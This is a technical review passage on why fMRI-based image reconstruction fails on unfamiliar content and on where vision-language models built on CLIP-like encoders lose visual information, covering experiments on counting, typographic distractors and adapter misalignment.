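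The paper shows examples of these matches but not how often they occurred, and a few would be expected by chance. Suppose that the test images are split evenly among 40 subjects and that each generated picture shows one of these subjects at random. If the five pictures for each test image vary independently, at least one shows the right subject in 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%, of cases, which is about 117 of the 982 test images. If all five always show the same subject, the figure is 2.5%, or about 25 images, still enough to fill a page of examples.

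The test is therefore good evidence against selecting pictures by their similarity to the answer. It doesn't show that real scans contribute nothing, because the researchers would have to apply the same selection to real and shuffled scans and compare the average scores to show that. Brain-Diffuser's results didn't depend on this kind of selection. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their procedure in a follow-up paper in June 2023, the year before the critique, and presented three randomly chosen pictures out of the five.

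### Similar images in training and test

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of the NSD images in two dimensions and found about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", was enough to describe each one, and most clusters contained both training and test images. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, but using a separate measure of visual similarity, they also found training images that closely resembled the test images in layout as well as subject. In the Deeprecon dataset, the closest training images looked quite different from the test images.

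The team then removed whole topics from NSD's training data. To predict the features of a skiing photograph, for example, they trained the regression without the skiing cluster. They compared each prediction with the average features of all 40 clusters and checked whether the correct cluster was closest. For many clusters, accuracy fell to 0%. A control regression, trained on the same number of images drawn from all clusters, did much better, so the smaller training set can't explain the drop. This is stronger evidence than the Deeprecon comparison because the participant, the scanner and the number of images stay the same.

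A more common measure hardly revealed the problem. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it is more similar to the right test image than to another one. Guessing gives 50%, and predictions for the removed subjects often scored higher than that. Suppose that the test images fall evenly into $k$ groups, and that a decoder always tells different groups apart but can only guess within a group. Its expected score is

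$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac12+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)$$

A decoder that recognises only which group a picture belongs to would score 75% with two groups and 98.75% with 40. A decoder can therefore get a nearly perfect score on NSD by recognising the picture's subject, without reconstructing anything else in the picture.

### Output dimension collapse

The failure on new subjects follows partly from the regression. Let $x_i$ be the voxel values for training image $i$ and $y_i$ the features to predict. Both systems use ridge regression, which chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

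$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y_i-W^\top x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the training scans and their features, the solution is $W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$. For a new scan $x$, the prediction is then

$$\hat y=W^\top x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\,y_i,\qquad m=X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x$$

Whatever the person saw, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the scan determines only the weights $m_i$. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction "output dimension collapse".

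To see what this means for two clusters, imagine that pictures have three features, for airplanes, giraffes and boats. All training images show either an airplane, with the features (1, 0, 0), or a giraffe, with (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has the form

$$a\,(1,0,0)+b\,(0,1,0)=(a,b,0)$$

If the participant looks at a boat, the right answer is (0, 0, 1), but the third number of the prediction is always zero, even if one voxel responds only to boats. Suppose the prediction from the scan is (0.3, 0.1, 0). These values are small, but their cosine similarity with the airplane is 0.95, and a generator that receives them is likely to draw an airplane.

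Real clusters are less tidy. Some airplane photographs include a little water, so the boat feature may vary slightly during training. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a voxel measures it with noise of 0.5. The best linear prediction multiplies the voxel's value by

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.01$$

The regression treats almost everything the voxel measures as noise, because nearly all of it was noise during training. For a real boat, whose boat feature is 1, it predicts about 0.01. Adding more photographs of airplanes and giraffes wouldn't help, because the boat feature would vary no more than before.

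### More clusters or more images

Shirakawa's team used a simulation to test the effect of variety in the training data. They generated artificial features in clusters, turned them into artificial brain activity with a fixed linear rule and some noise, and trained a regression to recover the features from that activity. They varied only the number of clusters, keeping the number of training samples at 500,000.

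With few training clusters, the regression correctly identified every sample from familiar clusters but none from new ones. With enough clusters, it did equally well on both. The number of clusters needed for 50% accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, whereas filling the whole feature space would take exponentially more clusters. Training data therefore only have to vary in every direction that matters, because the regression can combine directions it has learned separately.

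The simulation favours generalisation because the simulated brain activity is a linear function of the features. It still shows that variety can solve the problem without a change of method if the signal is good enough. NSD seems to have too little variety. The centres of 40 clusters can vary in at most 40 directions, whereas Ramesh's team needed 319 directions to reconstruct the embeddings of a different CLIP model accurately.

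Too few images can cause the same collapse. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that $n$ training targets span at most $n$ dimensions, even if they aren't clustered. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features for a picture consist of 257 × 768, or 197,376, numbers, but its predictions can vary in at most 8,859 dimensions. This count exaggerates the problem, since many of the numbers vary together. The researchers therefore measured the restriction directly, by calculating the combination of training targets closest to a test image's true features. No ordinary regression can do better than this combination $\hat y^{*}$, and the error of any prediction splits into two parts:

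$$\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2=\lVert\hat y-\hat y^{*}\rVert^2+\lVert\hat y^{*}-y\rVert^2$$

The second part of the error is unavoidable even with noise-free scans. With VGG19 features and all 1,200 Deeprecon training images, it made up 70% of the error for photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. With Brain-Diffuser's features, the share was even larger. The unavoidable error grew as the team reduced the training set to 150 images, and it was also large when training and test images came from the same categories. A shortage of training images therefore adds error separately from a lack of variety.

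The calculation needs no brain data, so researchers can check a set of images before they pay for any scans.

### What the failures say about CLIP

In these systems, CLIP's encoders only supply the targets for training the regressions. At test time the input is a brain scan, and the encoders never process the test image. When a system draws a realistic scene for a plain shape, it is therefore not because CLIP encoded the shape incorrectly. The narrow choice of images isn't due to CLIP either.

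Collapse also occurs without CLIP. Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's regression with an ordinary one and kept the VGG19 features. They used a generator with only weak assumptions about what pictures look like, and the reconstructions were blurred. With Brain-Diffuser, whose generator is a diffusion model, the pictures looked like photographs but differed from the originals. The generator therefore determines what a wrong prediction looks like. A diffusion model fills in missing information with plausible details, which makes the loss harder to notice than in a blurred picture.

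This changes how much we can infer from a realistic picture. Suppose one reconstruction in ten is faithful, and all the faithful ones look realistic. If 5% of the others look realistic too, a realistic picture has a 69% chance of being faithful. If a better generator makes 95% of the others look realistic, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the decoding is no worse.

CLIP does contribute to the problem in two ways. First, its features don't preserve enough of the picture, at least for this generator. Shirakawa and colleagues gave Brain-Diffuser's components the true features of a test image, as if the decoding had been perfect. The compression network's features produced a close copy, while CLIP's produced a picture of the right subject that clearly differed from the original. The researchers could recover images reasonably well from about the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers, and from the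 15th with a generator trained on natural images. As with DALL-E 2, some of the missing detail might still be present in CLIP's features.

Second, CLIP's features are hard to predict from separate groups of voxels. A sparse regression selects a different small set of voxels for each feature, so its predictions aren't confined to combinations of the training targets. Shirakawa's team had suggested that this could reduce the collapse, and iCNN selects voxels this way. But when Otsuka's team compared the two kinds of regression on Deeprecon, the sparse one was only slightly better with VGG19 features and no better with CLIP features. They suggest that CLIP spreads each piece of information over many numbers, so that each number depends on many voxels. Because the gain with VGG19 was small, voxel selection alone probably doesn't explain iCNN's success. Its choice of features and its way of generating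 pictures seem to matter more.

The predicted features are also blends that no encoder produced, so the diffusion model may handle them badly for the same reason that DALL-E 2's decoder handled unfamiliar vectors badly. None of these experiments measured this effect separately.

### Newer decoders

Later systems often replace the linear regression with a neural network, which isn't strictly limited to combinations of its training targets. Otsuka and colleagues warn that this may not be enough to avoid the limit, because some very wide networks behave like linear models during training. They also report that the journal version of Shirakawa's study found similar collapse in nonlinear systems.

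Many developers still test on NSD. *NeurIPS* (2026), named after its decoder rather than the conference, uses NSD's test set and the same diffusion model as Brain-Diffuser. It uses that model with the same settings for every decoder it compares, so at least a better generator can't be mistaken for better decoding. *Dynadiff* (2025) reports that its decoder reconstructs images with unusual content less accurately. One of its failures is a photograph of scissors and pens, a rare subject in NSD. The paper gives this only as an example, but we would expect such a failure from narrow training data.

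The most direct recent test is *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026). It removes chosen concepts from the training data of Brain-Diffuser and two newer decoders, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, and tests them on images that contain those concepts. It then adds synthetic scans, made by a model that predicts a person's brain activity from an image. These improved reconstruction of the missing concepts, which supports the view that a lack of variety in the training data is a major cause of poor reconstructions. But if the model that generated the scans had learned about these concepts from other people's real scans, part of the gain would come from additional brain data. The paper also warns that identification scores can stay above chance even when the missing concept doesn't appear in the reconstruction.

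Other researchers test decoders on pictures that people imagine. This changes the brain activity as well as the content, so a failure is harder to interpret. *MIRAGE* (2025) notes that MindEye2 often does badly on imagined pictures, and it bases its own decoder partly on Brain-Diffuser's design, which seems more robust. But on the simple stimuli that participants imagined in *NSD-Imagery* (2025), Brain-Diffuser scored 44.5% in pairwise identification with CLIP features, below the 50% expected from guessing. MindEye2's predecessor scored 58.4% and iCNN 68.0%. On a measure based on an early layer of an image classifier, all three scored below 50%, and iCNN was the worst at 27.4%. So although iCNN worked on Deeprecon's shapes when people saw them, it isn't reliable for simple stimuli that they only imagine.

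## Language models that see through a contrastive encoder

Many language models that accept images receive them through a contrastive encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP. When such a model makes a mistake about an image, the encoder may have lost the relevant detail, but the error can also come from the language model itself or from the part that connects the two.

### How the encoder is connected

In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, CLIP's image encoder turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patch vectors. A small network called an adapter converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer. Developers usually start with a pretrained encoder and language model, so they only have to train the adapter from scratch.

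As with image generators, no later component can restore information the encoder has discarded. If the encoder produces exactly the same vectors for a picture of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right, even the best language model can only guess which way each dog faces. It can sometimes guess well because it has learned what is usual (birds have two legs), but those answers don't come from the picture.

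Two different pictures rarely get exactly the same vectors, and the adapter and language model can learn to magnify a slight difference. LLaVA also receives the patch vectors, which can contain details missing from the final embedding used for match scores. A low match score therefore doesn't prove that the language model lacks the information.

### Pictures that CLIP hardly tells apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the idea behind MultiMon, the search for different sentences with similar embeddings, to images. The researchers proceeded as follows:

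1. They embedded images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics with CLIP and with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.
2. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.
3. They looked for a visible difference between the two images and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 image pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, equivalent to about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent. The model scores date from late 2023, so they don't describe current systems.

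A model that can't tell two images apart and gives the same answer for both gets no credit for the pair, so it can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. The first version of LLaVA scored 5.5%, probably because it gave the same answer for both images in most pairs.

The researchers tried to rule out the language model as the cause by changing the format of the questions. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two answer options, and 37.3% when they numbered the options instead of lettering them. The format made little difference, but the fault could still lie in the language model rather than the encoder, because a language model that ignored the picture and relied on what is usual would also score about the same in each format.

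### Nine kinds of visual detail

GPT-4 sorted the MMVP questions into nine types. For each type, the researchers then tested contrastive models, without a language model, on 15 pairs of images with short descriptions. To get a pair right, a model had to match both images with the right descriptions. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Type of detail | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN ViT-H/14 |
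|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State or condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Number | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Physical structure | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

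*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data help only with colour and the state of an object. But SigLIP and DFN also did much better on viewpoint, and their averages are about twice that of OpenAI's model. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose original pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 confused. Each type has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes a score by 6.7 points. A model with five billion parameters averaged only 33.3%, so size alone doesn't seem to help much.

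The researchers compared CLIP's scores on the nine types with those of the language models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, but it was also 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for its successor, Gemini. It was 0.31 for GPT-4V. These figures fit the view that the language models inherit CLIP's errors. But each correlation uses only nine data points (the 95% interval for 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9), and some types of detail may be hard for any model.

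Changing the encoder gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the CLIP features in the first LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Giving the language model both sets of vectors, alternating between CLIP and DINOv2, raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without this loss. So DINOv2 supplied information that CLIP's features either lacked or held in a form the language model could not easily use.

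The same experiments also show that much depends on the rest of the system. At the same image resolution, the first LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Both use CLIP, but LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and more training data. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised the score by only another 6.6 points. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because guessing would also give 24.7%.

### Written words in real scenes

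CLIP reads words in images because web captions often repeat them. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this misleads contrastive models and the language models built on them. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". In a second version of each photograph, the researchers covered the word with the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the written word.

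The handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 contrastive models. The average includes 13 small models trained on relatively little data, whose accuracy changed by less than two points, presumably because they had never learned to recognize written words. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

Larger contrastive models weren't more robust, but training data made a large difference. A ViT-B/16 model trained on CommonPool, a web collection, still got 88.7% of the photographs with words right. The figure was 71.2% when the model was trained only on the part of CommonPool that got high match scores from OpenAI's CLIP. Filtering by CLIP's scores probably favours pictures that contain the words of their captions and so leads models trained on them to read words in images, in line with the theory for filtered data.

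The table shows the accuracy (%) of several language models. The three LLaVA models all use the encoder in the first row.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, high resolution | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
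| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Using its match score, CLIP identified the object in only a third of the photographs with visible words, but the largest LLaVA identified it in 85%. The encoder must therefore have passed on enough information to recognise most of the objects. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. Other factors must matter too, since Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B, and Llama 3.2 90B did worse than LLaVA 34B.

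The researchers also trained LLaVA-1.5 with a different encoder. On its own, this encoder chose the right object in 74.8% of the photographs with visible words, more than twice as often as OpenAI's. But LLaVA was less accurate on these photographs with the new encoder (45.5%) than with OpenAI's (54.7%). The visible words lowered both versions' accuracy by more than 40 points, so the more robust encoder didn't help. This is probably because the encoder's robustness comes from how it forms its final embedding, which LLaVA doesn't use. The test involved only one small language model and two encoders, and Westerhoff's team cite other work in which an encoder trained to resist manipulated images did make LLaVA more robust.

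Adding a warning about misleading text to the prompt didn't help. Such errors can also have physical consequences. In *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), a simulated household robot picked up the wrong object because CLIP had misidentified it.

### Counting beyond the trained range

Counting is one of the nine weak points listed in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, so it is a good case for checking where an error arises. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of a Go board. Its language part had learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures showed at most 49 black stones.

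The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones. From 50 on, its accuracy was practically zero, although it could still count 75 characters in a text. To find out whether the encoder still registered the stones, the researchers trained a simple classifier $p$ to decide from each patch vector $z_i$ whether the patch contained a black stone ($p=1$) or not ($p=0$). They then added up the results for all 361 patches:

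$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361}p(z_i)$$

They compared this sum with the true number $N_G$ and the model's answer $N_P$. The difference $|N_H-N_G|$ measures the encoder's error, and $|N_H-N_P|$ measures the error that arises later. The encoder's error was zero for up to 120 stones, although the classifier, too, had trained only on boards with at most 49. The later error rose sharply at 50 stones. For example, if a board had 75 stones and the model answered "49", the encoder's error would be 0 and the later error 26.

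The classifier could have found a signal that the model doesn't use. To check, the researchers blocked one to five of the vectors the classifier had marked as stones, on boards within the trained range. The model's answer fell by exactly the number of vectors blocked.

The sum shows that the encoder registered every stone, but not that the model represented "75", because the researchers did the adding themselves. In a second experiment, the model classified whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So it represented the quantity to some extent but couldn't express it as a number. Its wrong counts were often 49, the largest number in its visual training, or small numbers such as 5 and 6.

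This small encoder had learned only from Go boards and was not a contrastive model, so Pang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on boards with 6 × 6 positions. Its accuracy fell steeply above five stones and was close to zero at 15. But the sum from the patch vectors was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and a similar classifier was still over 99% accurate in the first 40 layers of the language model. They had designed the pictures so that each stone fitted exactly into the area covered by one vector. In a photograph of overlapping sheep, the count might well go wrong in the encoder, before the language model processes the image.

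### Concepts missing from the adapter's training

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, varied the objects in a connected model's training data, much as the counting experiment had varied quantities. Before training LLaVA-1.5, they removed all examples of certain concepts, such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from its image-text data and replaced CLIP with an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. This encoder had learned to recognise the objects without any training on text, and the language model had learned their names but had never received images of them.

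The model named the concepts missing from its training data in 21.5% of the test images, compared with 87.3% when it was trained on the full data. For a much smaller model whose encoder and language model stayed fixed, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The encoders could recognise all of these objects, so the failure must come from the connection between the encoder and the language model.

The test counted an answer as correct only if it contained the concept's name, so the model's description of a pizza as "a large, round pie with a crust" counted as wrong, even though it shows that much of the visual information had reached the language model. But the model also misidentified an umbrella as a colourful kite.

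An adapter can extend to new concepts only if the picture vectors are arranged like the word vectors. Suppose that the encoder's vector for a zebra is the sum of its vectors for a horse and for stripes. A linear adapter $T$ that has learned the words for the other two will then produce

$$T(v_{\text{zebra}})=T(v_{\text{horse}})+T(v_{\text{stripes}})=w_{\text{horse}}+w_{\text{stripes}}$$

where $v$ stands for picture vectors and $w$ for word vectors. This is the right output only if the word "zebra" also has a vector equal to that sum. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map between two such sets of vectors exists only if every relation of this kind among the picture vectors also holds among the word vectors.

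In practice, many relations don't carry over between text and image encoders. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the United Kingdom, by calculating the fourth term from the other three. The correct term was among the ten concepts nearest to the result over 75% of the time for every text encoder, but less than 45% of the time for every image encoder. This makes sense because a photograph of Paris doesn't show that it is a capital. The researchers expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because images and text differ in content. It is plausible that the two will never match completely, but an adapter trained on more concepts has fewer unfamiliar ones to handle.

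With CLIP as the encoder, LLaVA named the concepts in 95.3% of the images, but this version's training data included those concepts. CLIP's vectors are already trained to match text, so LLaVA might handle concepts missing from its own training data better with CLIP, but that comparison can't show whether it does. This matters in practice because CLIP's training data covers many things that the adapter's doesn't. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, while *Eyes Wide Shut?* trained its LLaVA-1.5 models on about 1.3 million examples.

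The researchers also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders. The more closely an encoder's arrangement of concepts matched the language model's, the higher that version tended to score on MMVP and three other tests of simple visual errors. The match had almost no relation to scores on two tests that require more reasoning. This difference makes it less likely that the better-matched encoders were just better at everything, but it doesn't prove that a closer match would reduce the errors.

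### When the usual answer overrides the picture

A language model can also receive the right information and still give the usual answer. When shown a picture of a peacock with three legs, many models answer that it has two. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake because they can't count the legs or because their knowledge of peacocks overrides what the picture shows. The researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5", and then asked about the peacock.

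The test covered number, colour, shape, direction and position. For each, it included ordinary pictures, where the usual answer was right, and altered ones, where it was wrong. With 16 examples in the prompt, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen equally on both kinds of picture.

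Examples in the prompt do not change the encoder or any other part of the model, so the vectors for the peacock are the same with and without them. Those vectors must therefore already have contained the information needed for the corrected answers. The model could also have learned only to avoid the usual answer, but then its accuracy on ordinary pictures should have fallen sharply. In counting, that accuracy did fall by 6 to 7 points, so avoiding the usual answer may explain part of the gain of about 30 points.

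Models from four other families, all with roughly 30 billion parameters, improved too. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and the one with 8 billion parameters became worse at telling which way objects in altered pictures were facing. Wang and colleagues also found that examples help little when the visual ability is weak or missing.

This result changes how to read Pang's finding for Qwen3-VL-32B. The same model gained 32.6 points on the altered counting pictures from examples alone, so the link between quantity and number word exists, at least for small numbers of legs, but the model doesn't always use it. A Go board with 15 stones has no usual answer to suppress, and the link itself may be missing there.

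### Locating the fault

Each of these experiments suggests a check that can be applied to other errors. For a model that mistakes the direction a dog is facing, the checks would be:

1. Train a simple classifier to read the direction from the encoder's patch vectors, and test it on new pictures. If it succeeds, the encoder has kept the information.
2. Repeat this with the vectors that leave the adapter. If the direction was readable before the adapter but isn't afterwards, the adapter has lost it.
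3. Describe the scene in words and ask the same question. If the answer is still wrong, the language model can't do the task, whatever the picture.
4. Put solved examples in the prompt. If they correct the error on unusual pictures without causing new ones on ordinary pictures, the model had the information but preferred the usual answer.
5. If the first three checks find no fault and examples don't help, add pictures of dogs with their directions to the adapter's training data, and leave the encoder unchanged. An improvement shows that the connection was missing.

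Success in the first check is much more informative than failure. If a classifier identifies the direction correctly on new pictures, this shows that the encoder's vectors contain that information, provided that direction doesn't correlate with something else in the pictures, such as grass under all the dogs facing left. If the classifier fails, the vectors may still contain the information in a form that only a more complex classifier could read. The strongest evidence of an encoder fault is therefore several kinds of classifier failing on one encoder's vectors but succeeding on another's for the same pictures.

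Replacing the encoder in the whole system seems more direct but is harder to interpret, because the adapter and usually the language model must be retrained. In Westerhoff's experiment, the new encoder also lowered accuracy on photographs without visible words, from 97.2% to 89.7%. This general decline could have hidden a benefit of the more robust encoder.
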